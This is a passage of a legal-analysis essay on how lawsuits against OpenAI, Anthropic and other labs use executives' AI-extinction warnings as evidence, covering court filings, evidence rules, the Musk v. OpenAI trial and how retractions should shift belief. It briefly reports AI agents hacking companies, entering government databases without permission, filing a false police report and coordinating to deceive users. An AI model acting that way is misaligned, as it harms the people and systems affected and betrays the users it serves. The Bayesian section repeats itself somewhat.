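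*OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of the separate suits brought by victims of the university shooting. OpenAI argued that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product. It can make both arguments without retracting Altman's warnings. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that the plaintiffs had amended their claims and OpenAI had again moved to dismiss. If Florida's state courts agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, the state's two product-liability claims would fail regardless of how much Altman knew.

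### A request to be tied to the mast

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Florida court for a temporary injunction. He wants six orders, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). One would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval. The other five deal with more ordinary consumer protection, such as keeping minors off ChatGPT and stopping the company from misrepresenting its accuracy.

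By then Altman and other leaders had called for the industry to slow down, and Uthmeier cited those calls to support his request for an injunction. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him as saying this is a rare injunction because "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it." He added, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In a video he said Altman could join the request if he meant what he said about slowing down.

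Uthmeier is treating a public statement almost as if it were a formal concession in the lawsuit, which it is not. He also overstates what Altman supported. Altman was asking for limits on the whole industry, whereas Uthmeier's order would restrict OpenAI but not Anthropic or Google. People who vote for higher taxes don't agree to pay extra on their own. OpenAI made roughly this argument in its reply. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that the company was willing to work with Florida and other states on policies that apply across the industry.

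Florida also claims in the motion that the defendants "admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works". This is closer to a confession than a forecast is, because engineers know first hand how much of their system they understand. But doctors also prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, and Florida still has to connect the defendants' ignorance to a harm.

As evidence of the danger itself, Uthmeier quotes Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He also cites a warning about loss of control from a member of OpenAI's board. The board member's warning is probably more useful against OpenAI, because Coxon no longer worked there when he wrote his.

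Three days before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The pause makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a temporary halt would ruin the company. It also lets OpenAI argue that an order is unnecessary, although a judge might reply that a company can end a voluntary pause at any time. At the end of September, the court had not yet ruled on the motion.

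### Eight states that argue from incidents

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report, 2026), which relays a Reuters story, the two main claims are that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety and that it created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) summarises the first claim as an allegation that OpenAI knowingly misled the public.

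Plaintiffs would normally use an executive's warning to prove knowledge, but the press coverage of these suits quotes none. The states concentrate on what the chatbot told its users. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accusing OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it gives dangerous medical advice. She doesn't need Altman's opinion of superintelligence to prove this, but she does need the advertisement, the advice, and proof that OpenAI knew about the advice when it published the advertisement.

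Kansas relies on events to show the larger danger. The tabloid RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) quotes a court filing in which Attorney General Kris Kobach lists AI agents "hacking into other companies" and "coordinating how to lie to and deceive their human users". Such incidents fall well short of a catastrophe, but they are better evidence than a forecast. A court can check them against logs and witnesses, and it doesn't have to decide whether an executive meant a warning seriously, as a joke or as a sales pitch.

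The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. The states will have to explain why their consumer protection laws cover this last demand, which has little to do with a teenager who received bad advice from a chatbot. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to age-specific protections and that the company offered to work with states on "realistic" AI policies.

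### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November are the plaintiffs who most need the warnings to be true. They want a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up, and are not suing over an injured user.

The advocacy groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it breaks another law. According to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a machine-assisted digest of press reports, they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Those allegations are close to California's definition of a nuisance. A nuisance claim is mostly about the effect on the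 public, so evidence of what the executives believed can support the claim but not prove it on its own.

The nonprofits nevertheless focus mostly on what the defendants know. CBS News quotes their allegation that the defendants know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". If a company's engineers have said this, the statement is valuable because they are describing their own work. It doesn't have to come from a chief executive, and specialists on both sides could testify about whether it is right.

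The prediction of catastrophe is different. According to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, the argument is that executives foresee possible catastrophes that their own companies could not realistically prevent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 25 percent chance of things going very badly, so he thinks they probably won't. The nonprofits can say that 25 percent is intolerable, and many people would agree, but Amodei has conceded nothing about how much risk the law should allow.

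The nonprofits' better evidence is again a list of incidents. The announcement in the Orlando Advocate mentions AI agents that hacked private companies, got into government databases without permission and submitted a false police report. The nonprofits need the executives' warnings only for the step from these events to human extinction, where the warnings are weakest. The companies did not immediately respond to CBS News when the suit was filed.

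### When support for a slowdown is the offence

Another group of plaintiffs objects to the slowdown itself. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026) describes the alleged offence as a "pace the frontier" collaboration. By 27 October, SpaceXAI wanted to split from the case and arbitrate, and the subscribers had asked a federal judge in California to refuse.

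The subscribers are using the executives' words as possible parts of an agreement, not to prove a danger or what somebody knew about it. If one company says "we will slow down if you do" and another says "agreed", those words form the agreement. The hearsay rule doesn't apply to them, because an offer is neither true nor false.

The difficulty is showing that there was a deal. CBS News reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk voiced support for an industrywide slowdown after an Anthropic employee's warning. It dates this to October, which is too late, since the suit was already a few weeks old by then. Three people may say the same thing because they conspired or because they read the same news. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can't proceed by alleging only parallel behaviour, with nothing to suggest an agreement. Antitrust law also generally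 protects companies that jointly lobby the government, including for a law that would slow them all down.

If there was an agreement, proving that AI is dangerous would probably not help the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because a group of competitors may not decide that competition is bad for the public. An executive could therefore be right about extinction and still break the law by agreeing with rivals to slow down.

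Uthmeier says the statements show that OpenAI would welcome an order to stop, while the subscribers say similar statements show an unlawful plan to stop. Both could be right, since a company that slows down because a court ordered it to has not conspired with anybody.

### Standing, imminence, causation and a workable order

Even a judge who believed every warning would have to settle other questions before halting an industry's work, starting with whether these plaintiffs may sue. State attorneys general have authority under their own statutes, but a private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify this way if the practice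 threatens its existing mission and the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit. The nonprofits therefore have a fair chance, but it depends more on their financial records than on anything Amodei has said. Their case would be harder in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation can't create standing by spending money to oppose what the defendant does.

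Imminence is harder to prove with the warnings. Courts do stop harm before it happens, but usually only if it is likely and near, and Amodei's 25 percent came without a date. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste site that had not yet hurt anyone, because experts had shown that substantial injury was highly probable. A one-in-four chance doesn't meet that standard. But Justice Ryan, who agreed with the result, thought a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is severe. If that is the rule, 25 percent is far more than enough when the possible harm is the end of civilization, and perhaps 1 percent is too.

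Ryan's approach makes sense, and the nonprofits should urge something like it in California, where the Illinois case is not binding. Its weakness is that almost any probability would be enough if the harm were large enough, so a judge would have to be strict about where the number came from. In *Wilsonville*, witnesses described the site and the chemicals and answered questions about them, but Amodei's figure has no published calculation that an opposing expert could challenge.

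The causation question differs in each kind of case. In the suits over deaths, OpenAI blames the person who pulled the trigger, and Altman's views on superintelligence don't bear on that. The nonprofits' suit concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the question is whether stopping these five companies would prevent it. The 2023 statement that several of their leaders signed was about the risk from AI in general, so each company can say that it fears what somebody else will build, and that a freeze would leave developers in other countries free to build it. The nonprofits can answer that a defendant doesn't escape an order just because others are causing the same harm, but they would still need evidence of how much a freeze would reduce the risk.

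Finally, the judge has to write an order that a company can follow and a court can enforce. The Clarkson plaintiffs wanted safety measures to prevent the technology "from surpassing human intelligence and harming others", which no engineer could turn into a test. The eight states would allow self-improving models only if OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. There is no accepted way to establish this, so the order would either be a permanent ban or let OpenAI judge its own compliance. Florida's demand for third-party approval is the most practical of the three, because a judge can at least check whether somebody independent has signed off. The judge would still have to decide who is qualified, and whether a small update to an old model counts as developing a new one. Executives' warnings that AI may kill everyone don't help with any of this, because they don't specify which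 version would.

### The tobacco precedent

Tobacco is the obvious model for a case built from an industry's own words. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), after a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major American cigarette companies had broken federal racketeering law by deceiving the public for roughly fifty years. An appeals court upheld most of her findings in 2009.

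Much of the evidence consisted of private documents that contradicted public denials. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The denials gave the government false statements to challenge, and the private documents proved that the companies knew they were false.

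AI executives have warned about extinction in public, so plaintiffs can easily prove notice. They don't need a leaked memo to show that Altman has worried about the end of the world. But the same publicity makes concealment hard to prove. Fraud requires a deception, and it is difficult to argue that a man hid a danger he kept bringing up on stage. Tobacco companies defended themselves against individual smokers by arguing that everybody already knew cigarettes were dangerous. AI companies could use their executives' warnings to make the same argument.

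The comparison works much better for the claims about ChatGPT and teenagers. OpenAI did reassure the public, and Florida alleges that the company's own staff had objected to rushed testing. If Florida obtained internal reports showing that OpenAI knew the chatbot encouraged self-harm while it was telling parents that teenagers were safe, the state would have a case much like the government's against Philip Morris, and it would not need to cite the warnings about extinction.

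Private documents about extinction could also matter. They might show that executives think the danger is much greater than they admit, as Coxon says some of them do, or that executives think it is nonsense and talk about it to attract attention. The second finding would greatly help anyone alleging deception but badly hurt the nonprofits, who need the warnings to be true.

Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, which began to appear in newspapers and on television only in 2017, after years of appeals. She did not stop them from selling cigarettes. The government had proved decades of fraud about a product that was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, yet the remedy mostly restricted what the companies could say about it. The plaintiffs who want to freeze AI go further by asking a court to control what companies may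 build.

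## Does a later softening or retraction cancel a warning?

Softening a warning later does not cancel it, but can change how much it should count. In court, the original statement remains available as evidence, and the speaker can explain why he no longer stands by it. Outside court, the effect depends mostly on why he softened it. If an executive tones down a warning because his company is courting investors, we learn little about the danger from the change. If new evidence convinced him he was wrong, his retraction may deserve as much weight as the warning did.

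### Formal concessions and ordinary remarks

The law is strictest with a party who made the original statement as a formal step in a lawsuit. Such a statement, called a judicial admission, takes the point out of dispute. If a plaintiff in federal court alleges that Altman runs OpenAI and OpenAI's answer agrees, nobody has to prove it, and OpenAI can't call a witness to contradict it. Under Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant whose answer doesn't deny an allegation usually concedes it too.

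A plaintiff can also seek a concession under Rule 36 by sending the other side written statements to admit or deny. A party that doesn't respond within 30 days admits them. Anthropic would probably admit that Amodei gave a 25 percent estimate, since he gave it in front of an audience, but it would surely refuse to admit that the estimate was right.

A judge may let a party withdraw even a formal admission under Rule 36 if that would help the court decide the case on its merits and would not unfairly harm the opponent. The admission also has no force outside that lawsuit, so a second plaintiff could not rely on it.

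When a party amends a complaint or an answer, the old version no longer binds it, but the other side can still offer that version as evidence, and the party can contradict it. In *Kunglig Järnvägsstyrelsen v. Dexter & Carpenter* (1929), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the abandoned passage remains "a statement once seriously made by an authorized agent". The federal appeals court for the western states applied the same rule in *Huey v. Honeywell* (1996). An abandoned pleading therefore becomes an evidentiary admission, which Amodei's remark at the Axios summit was from the start. He can explain the remark, but retracting it would not erase it.

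A retraction doesn't change whether a statement was against the speaker's interest, because a court judges that as of when he spoke. In *Chambers v. Mississippi*, the Supreme Court trusted McDonald's confessions to his friends even though he had retracted a written one.

### When a witness changes his story

If Altman testified that he had never thought AI likely to destroy humanity, a lawyer could confront him with what he said in 2015. Federal Rule of Evidence 613 governs this. AAJ's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024), a summary for trial lawyers, says that a witness must now normally get a chance to explain or deny an earlier statement before the other side introduces separate proof of it. That protection doesn't cover a party's own statements, so Altman would not have it if he were a defendant.

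The rule applies only if the two statements conflict. An executive who testifies "I thought 25 percent in 2025, and I think 5 percent now" confirms that he made the old estimate, so he hasn't contradicted it. A lawyer can still ask why his estimate changed and whether the lawsuit had anything to do with it.

The federal rules long allowed jurors to use a non-party witness's earlier conflicting statement to doubt his testimony, but not as evidence that the earlier statement was true unless he had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered the removal of that limit from Rule 801(d)(1)(A). The change takes effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress passes a law to stop it, and it also applies to pending cases as far as is just and practicable.

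Under the new wording, jurors may treat a witness's inconsistent earlier statement as evidence that what it says is true, if the witness testifies and the other side can cross-examine him about it. In reasoning published by U.S. Courts, the drafting committee thought the old worries about proof were overdone and saw no reason to think that an unrecorded remark is harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact. BARBRI's *Prior Inconsistent Statements in Social Media and Inactive Websites*, a course for lawyers, points out that the change covers social media posts and pages on company websites.

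The amendment matters little for Altman or Amodei, whose words a plaintiff can already use against their companies. It matters more for people like Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic when he posted his warning. If he testified in federal court that no executive had ever expressed fear to him, the old rule would have let jurors use his post only to doubt his testimony. Under the amended rule, they could also treat the post as evidence that executives had expressed fear to him, much as California's section 1235 already allows.

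Executives can sometimes use their own earlier statements too. If a plaintiff claimed that Altman had invented a more optimistic view for a lawsuit, OpenAI could try to rebut this with an interview from years earlier in which he expressed the same view. Under *Tome v. United States* (1995), the interview would have to predate the alleged motive to lie. A 2023 interview would predate the 2026 lawsuits, but not OpenAI's wish to sell ChatGPT.

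### Contradictions the law will not accept

Some changes of story go too far for a court to accept, but the rules against them mostly concern what people say in litigation.

One such rule applies at summary judgment, when a party asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because there is no real factual dispute. Someone who gave damaging answers under oath at a deposition cannot create a dispute by signing an affidavit that says the opposite, which lawyers call a sham affidavit. In *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems* (1999), the Supreme Court noted that lower courts expect the party at least to explain the contradiction. *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), an appeals court decision, adds that the contradiction must be clear for the rule to apply, and that a witness may still correct an honest mistake or respond to newly discovered evidence.

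Judicial estoppel stops a party that has won with one position from later taking the opposite one. In the 1970s, New Hampshire settled a dispute with Maine over lobster fishing by agreeing that their border along the Piscataqua River ran down the middle of the main shipping channel. More than twenty years later, it claimed the whole river up to the Maine shore. In *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), the Supreme Court barred the new claim. It looked mainly at whether the two positions clearly conflicted, whether a court had accepted the first one, and whether the switch would give New Hampshire an unfair advantage.

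Altman's 2015 remark fails that test because he did not make it in a court proceeding and no court relied on it. Judicial estoppel would therefore not stop OpenAI from calling extinction far-fetched in every lawsuit it faces, though a jury might dislike the change of position.

Judges are also suspicious of witnesses who take back their testimony after a conviction. New York's highest court wrote in *People v. Shilitano* (1916) that there is "no form of proof so unreliable as recanting testimony". Justice Brennan agreed in *Dobbert v. Wainwright* (1984) that such testimony deserves great suspicion, even though he was arguing in favour of the prisoner. Witnesses may recant because somebody has threatened them, paid them or made them feel guilty. Courts also want convictions to be final.

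Pressure is also a good reason to be suspicious of an executive's retraction, since he may have investors to please and lawyers to obey. But a public argument about AI has no equivalent of the courts' desire for finality. A recanting witness also usually says he lied or was mistaken about something he saw, while an executive who lowers his estimate may have been honest both times. Courts also assume that the witness's first statement was more reliable because he made it under oath and was cross-examined, but Altman was neither under oath nor cross-examined at the Airbnb conference.

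### Can the newer statement go in with the old one?

OpenAI would want the jury to hear Altman's 2015 remark together with his later, softer view. The rule on completeness lets OpenAI introduce the rest of the 2015 remark, but a cheerful interview eight years later is not part of that remark. To get the interview before the jury, OpenAI would have to convince the judge that the old remark is misleading without it, or call Altman to testify.

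*Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988) shows what the principle is for. A Navy flight instructor sued over a crash that killed his wife, who was also a pilot. He had written a long letter arguing that the engine lost power. The manufacturer's lawyer questioned him about two passages in it that seemed to blame her, and the trial judge would not let his own lawyer ask about the rest. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because it gave the jury a distorted picture of his view.

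The federal rule became broader in December 2023. DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence Effective December 1, 2023* shows that a party can now add the missing part even over a hearsay objection, and the committee's notes on its later amendment explain that the rule also covers unrecorded conversations. So if Coxon quoted one sentence expressing fear from a private conversation with an executive, Anthropic could introduce the executive's next sentence if fairness required it.

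### How Altman and Amodei moved

Altman's public position has softened, changed subject and hardened again since 2015. On 16 May 2023, he testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman discussed jobs in his reply. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus spoke.

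Two weeks later he signed the sentence about the risk of extinction. He probably chose milder words for senators than he was willing to sign alongside researchers, since he is unlikely to have become much more frightened in that time. An executive's wording can therefore be a poor guide to his beliefs.

| Date | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman tells senators he fears "significant harm to the world" | Rewording |
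| November 2023 | Altman says "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Revision, with no reason in the words quoted |
| September 2024 | Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction | Silence |
| October 2024 | Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how well AI could turn out | Change of emphasis |
| May 2025 | Altman opposes a system of prior government approval for AI | Change of policy |
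| Early 2026 | OpenAI's lawyers describe an expert's views on AI risk as "alarmist" | Lawyers' position |
| September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agrees with its main point | Harder line, with reasons from Amodei |

The November 2023 interview comes closest to a retraction. If Altman was serious in 2015 when he said AI would probably end the world, he had changed his mind by the time of the interview. But he didn't contradict the sentence he had signed in May. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent doesn't think we are all going to go extinct, but can still want governments to treat the risk as a priority.

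*The Intelligence Age* is weaker evidence. The only downside it specifies is disruption to jobs, but people leave things out of essays for many reasons. Its omission of extinction would be stronger evidence if the essay were meant to list the dangers of AI.

In 2023 Altman proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. In May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a "heavy-handed" European-style approval process, he answered that it would be "disastrous". Critics saw a reversal, and he had changed his position on what the government should do, though not necessarily on how dangerous AI is. Someone can think the danger is grave and still oppose licensing because they think it would hand the technology to China. Still, the change makes it somewhat more likely that his fear had faded, since a frightened person should accept more delay.

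Amodei's record shows that a change in emphasis can be mistaken for a change of view. In October 2023 he gave a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong. A year later he published a long essay about curing diseases and ending poverty, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". In September 2025 he still put the chance at 25 percent.

His later wording was looser. If "really, really badly" covers more outcomes than the civilization-wide catastrophe he described in 2023, he implied a smaller chance of the worst ones by giving the same number. But he may have meant the same thing in both years.

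*We Must Pace the Frontier* took a harder line. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for the others. He also gave a reason that readers could examine, that AI systems across the industry were starting to help build their successors. Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

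A harder line can also be self-serving, since a slower race benefits a company that is ahead. The subscribers who brought the antitrust suit against the AI companies suspect a similar motive. However, Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators is more than talk if the company carries it out, because evaluators could find things it would rather keep private.

### OpenAI calls an expert a "doomer"

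OpenAI's lawyers moved furthest from Altman's old warnings in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the 2026 trial over whether the company had betrayed its charitable mission. Musk had hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify about the risks of AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views alarmist, "dystopian" and "speculative".

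Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement. The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the case, pointed out the contradiction. It added that OpenAI's own charter expresses concern about a reckless race to build AI, yet the company's lawyers were calling such concerns irrelevant.

At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk to humanity's existence at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, with no scientific basis, Local News Matters reported. He also argued that jurors might start worrying about their own families. Over a decade, those annual risks would compound to roughly 10 to 26 percent, almost exactly the range Amodei gave in 2023.

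In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Russell testify that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries "substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects, and malfunction", and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody addressed them.

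The judge's reasons were narrower than OpenAI's rhetoric. Russell had cited other people's probabilities of extinction, and Musk's lawyers confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert may not simply pass on hearsay, and she thought such unsupported numbers would prejudice the jury more than help it. She didn't find that extinction was impossible or that Russell was an alarmist. If a plaintiff offered Altman's own estimate against OpenAI, the hearsay objection would disappear, but the prejudice objection might remain.

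The same order supports the view that a court would exclude Coxon's post if a plaintiff offered it to prove Anthropic's executives were afraid. Musk wanted to use a former OpenAI executive's social media posts from May 2024 about why he had left, and the judge ruled that they were hearsay. Musk replied that he was offering them only to show that he'd had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn any sooner. The judge answered that Musk had already told the court in an earlier filing that he reached that conclusion in 2023. That filing undercut his new argument without the formal doctrine of estoppel.

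Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried again on 30 April to raise the risk of extinction with the jury. The judge told him that a federal court might one day hold a trial about the dangers of AI, but "that is not this trial", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports her observation that Musk was building a rival AI business despite the dangers.

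Russell testified in early May about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who slide into psychosis. He also warned that whichever company first built an AI better than people at most tasks would gain a growing lead over everyone else. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, this gave jurors a serious way to think about the race but didn't show that OpenAI had broken a founding promise. Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI* reports that OpenAI's lawyers established in cross-examination that he was not assessing the company's structure or its safety policies.

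The judge had kept out an expert's opinion on catastrophe, but the jury heard a similar one from Musk, the plaintiff, who runs a competing AI company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it.

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Musk's lawyers attacked his honesty, citing testimony from former colleagues and his stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The questioning Axios describes was about his dealings with people and money, so it did not settle whether he had honestly changed his mind about extinction.

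The verdict didn't settle that either. An advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal.

The motion against Russell is almost no evidence of what Altman believes, because OpenAI's lawyers had a good reason to file it whether he had lost his fear, still had it or had never had it. It also doesn't strictly contradict his signature, since a risk can deserve priority even if one professor can't calculate it. Words like "alarmist" are harder to reconcile with the signature, and the company chose to let its lawyers use them. In March, the company had attacked Russell's estimate, which started at 1 percent a year, as baseless. By October, Morgan Dwyer was telling New York's council on OpenAI's behalf that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe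 was not remotely acceptable.

### How much a softening should change our minds

An invented example shows why the speaker's circumstances matter. Suppose a listener is 75 percent confident that an executive believes his own warning, and the executive then softens it. Assume that someone who has stopped believing a warning has an 80 percent chance of softening it.

Suppose a listener is 75 percent confident that an executive believes his own warning, and that an executive who didn't believe it would soften it with probability 0.8. Under heavy commercial pressure, an executive who does believe it may also soften it, say with probability 0.6. The chance that he believes and softens is then 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45, and the chance that he doesn't believe and softens is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20. After he softens, the listener's confidence should therefore fall to 0.45/0.65, about 69 percent. If he is under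 no pressure and a believer would soften with probability only 0.1, the chance that he believes and softens drops to 0.075, and confidence falls to 0.075/0.275, about 27 percent.

The table also gives the listener's estimate of the danger itself. In the earlier invented example, a listener who began at 10 percent rose to about 16 percent on learning that an executive sincerely believed in the danger. With the same numbers, she would fall to about 5 percent on learning that he did not believe in it. The table averages these two figures, weighted by how confident she is that he believes in the danger. This assumes that softening depends only on what he believes and the pressure he is under.

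| What the executive does | Confidence that he believes the warning | Estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 75 percent | 13.5 percent |
| Softens under pressure | 69 percent | 12.9 percent |
| Softens without pressure | 27 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Keeps warning despite the pressure | 86 percent | 14.7 percent |

A listener puts the danger at 10 percent before hearing an executive's warning. If he later softens the warning under pressure, her new estimate barely changes. If he softens it without pressure, her estimate falls below 10 percent, so the retraction does more than cancel the warning. She should react this way if he seems to have known more when he retracted the warning than when he gave it.

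Altman has probably been closer to the second row for most of the time since ChatGPT came out, because he has had customers and investors to reassure. His later optimism is therefore weak evidence that he stopped worrying. If he did stop, he would have a hard time persuading anyone, because a worried executive with a company to protect would have said much the same.

Silence would change the estimate even less. If a believer leaves extinction out of a given essay 90 percent of the time and a non-believer leaves it out 99 percent of the time, the omission lowers confidence that the writer is a believer only from 75 to 73 percent.

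### When it is fair to take a warning back

Campaigners who quote an executive's old warning against him often imply that he had no right to change it. *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), by the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, examines when a speaker may withdraw a statement. It treats a commitment as public and separate from what the speaker privately believes. On this view, when Amodei asserts that AI may kill everyone, he takes on a duty to defend the claim if challenged, even if he secretly doubts it.

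In their view, whether he can withdraw the claim depends on the kind of conversation. In an open argument, where each side tries to persuade the other, people should be fairly free to withdraw claims, because otherwise nobody could learn from a good objection. A more rigorous exchange, with fixed concessions and strict rules for each move, leaves much less room to withdraw them. Interviews and blog posts resemble an open argument, while formal concessions in a lawsuit resemble moves in the more rigorous exchange.

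A speaker may withdraw a claim, but if it still follows from other things he maintains, his opponent may press him to give up one of those too. Suppose Altman said that AI posed no risk of extinction. A critic could fairly ask whether he also withdrew his signature from the 2023 statement, and why OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a race without time for safety precautions. He could withdraw all of these commitments, or say only that the risk is smaller than he once thought.

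A forecaster who has learned something new ought to change the forecast. A promise is different because other people may have acted on it. A researcher who joined OpenAI's safety team because the company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power would have a fair complaint if the company delivered far less, even if its leaders had sincerely become less worried.

People who follow the evidence must revise their estimates, often downwards. If Amodei's 25 percent were perfectly calibrated, a quarter of the dangers he rates at 25 percent would turn into disasters, and his estimate for the other three-quarters should eventually fall to zero. An honest person who gives such a warning will therefore usually end up retracting it, and critics will be able to quote the old number against him, even though he was not wrong to give it.

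This is more obvious when a warning has a deadline. Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2027 and 2028 pass without incident, the chance of a disaster before 2030 should shrink because less time is left. Anyone who kept repeating the old figure just to be consistent would be misleading the public.

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, found that the most accurate forecasters in tournaments about world events tended to update often and by small amounts. Those questions were about events that would soon happen or not, so the result may not carry over to extinction. But it counts against treating consistency as a sign of honesty. Amodei's number in 2025 was about the same as the top of his range in 2023, although AI had changed enormously in between. Good and bad news may have balanced out, but the lack of change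 needs explaining as much as a revision would.

An insincere executive can call any convenient softening a revision. Readers can check whether he says what changed his mind, and whether he could have known it at the time. They can also check whether an outsider could have predicted his revisions from his company's needs. An honest estimate may fall gradually in quiet years and rise sharply after bad news, but it shouldn't fall whenever the company needs money or faces a proposed law. Altman's shift between 2015 and 2023 looks bad by this standard, since his optimism grew along with OpenAI's business. His agreement with Amodei in September 2026 looks better, because it followed a summer of incidents with AI agents and gave Florida's attorney general something to quote against him within weeks.

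## Would holding warnings against executives stop them from warning?

Lawsuits have probably not silenced many AI executives so far. Plaintiffs have quoted executives' warnings since 2023, and the warnings have continued. But people sometimes stop speaking candidly when they expect to be punished for it, and the law protects candid statements only in a few narrow situations, which do not include a chief executive's interview.

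Dario Amodei gave a number when asked for his p(doom), and plaintiffs now quote it. His lawyers may advise him not to give any more, and an executive at another company who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent may decide never to mention it. The public would then hear less from the people who see the test results first, and what it did hear would be skewed toward reassurance, because executives who aren't worried lose nothing by saying so.

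Silence isn't perfectly safe either. Mark Zuckerberg has mostly played the danger down, and the four nonprofits sued Meta anyway.

### Where the law protects candour

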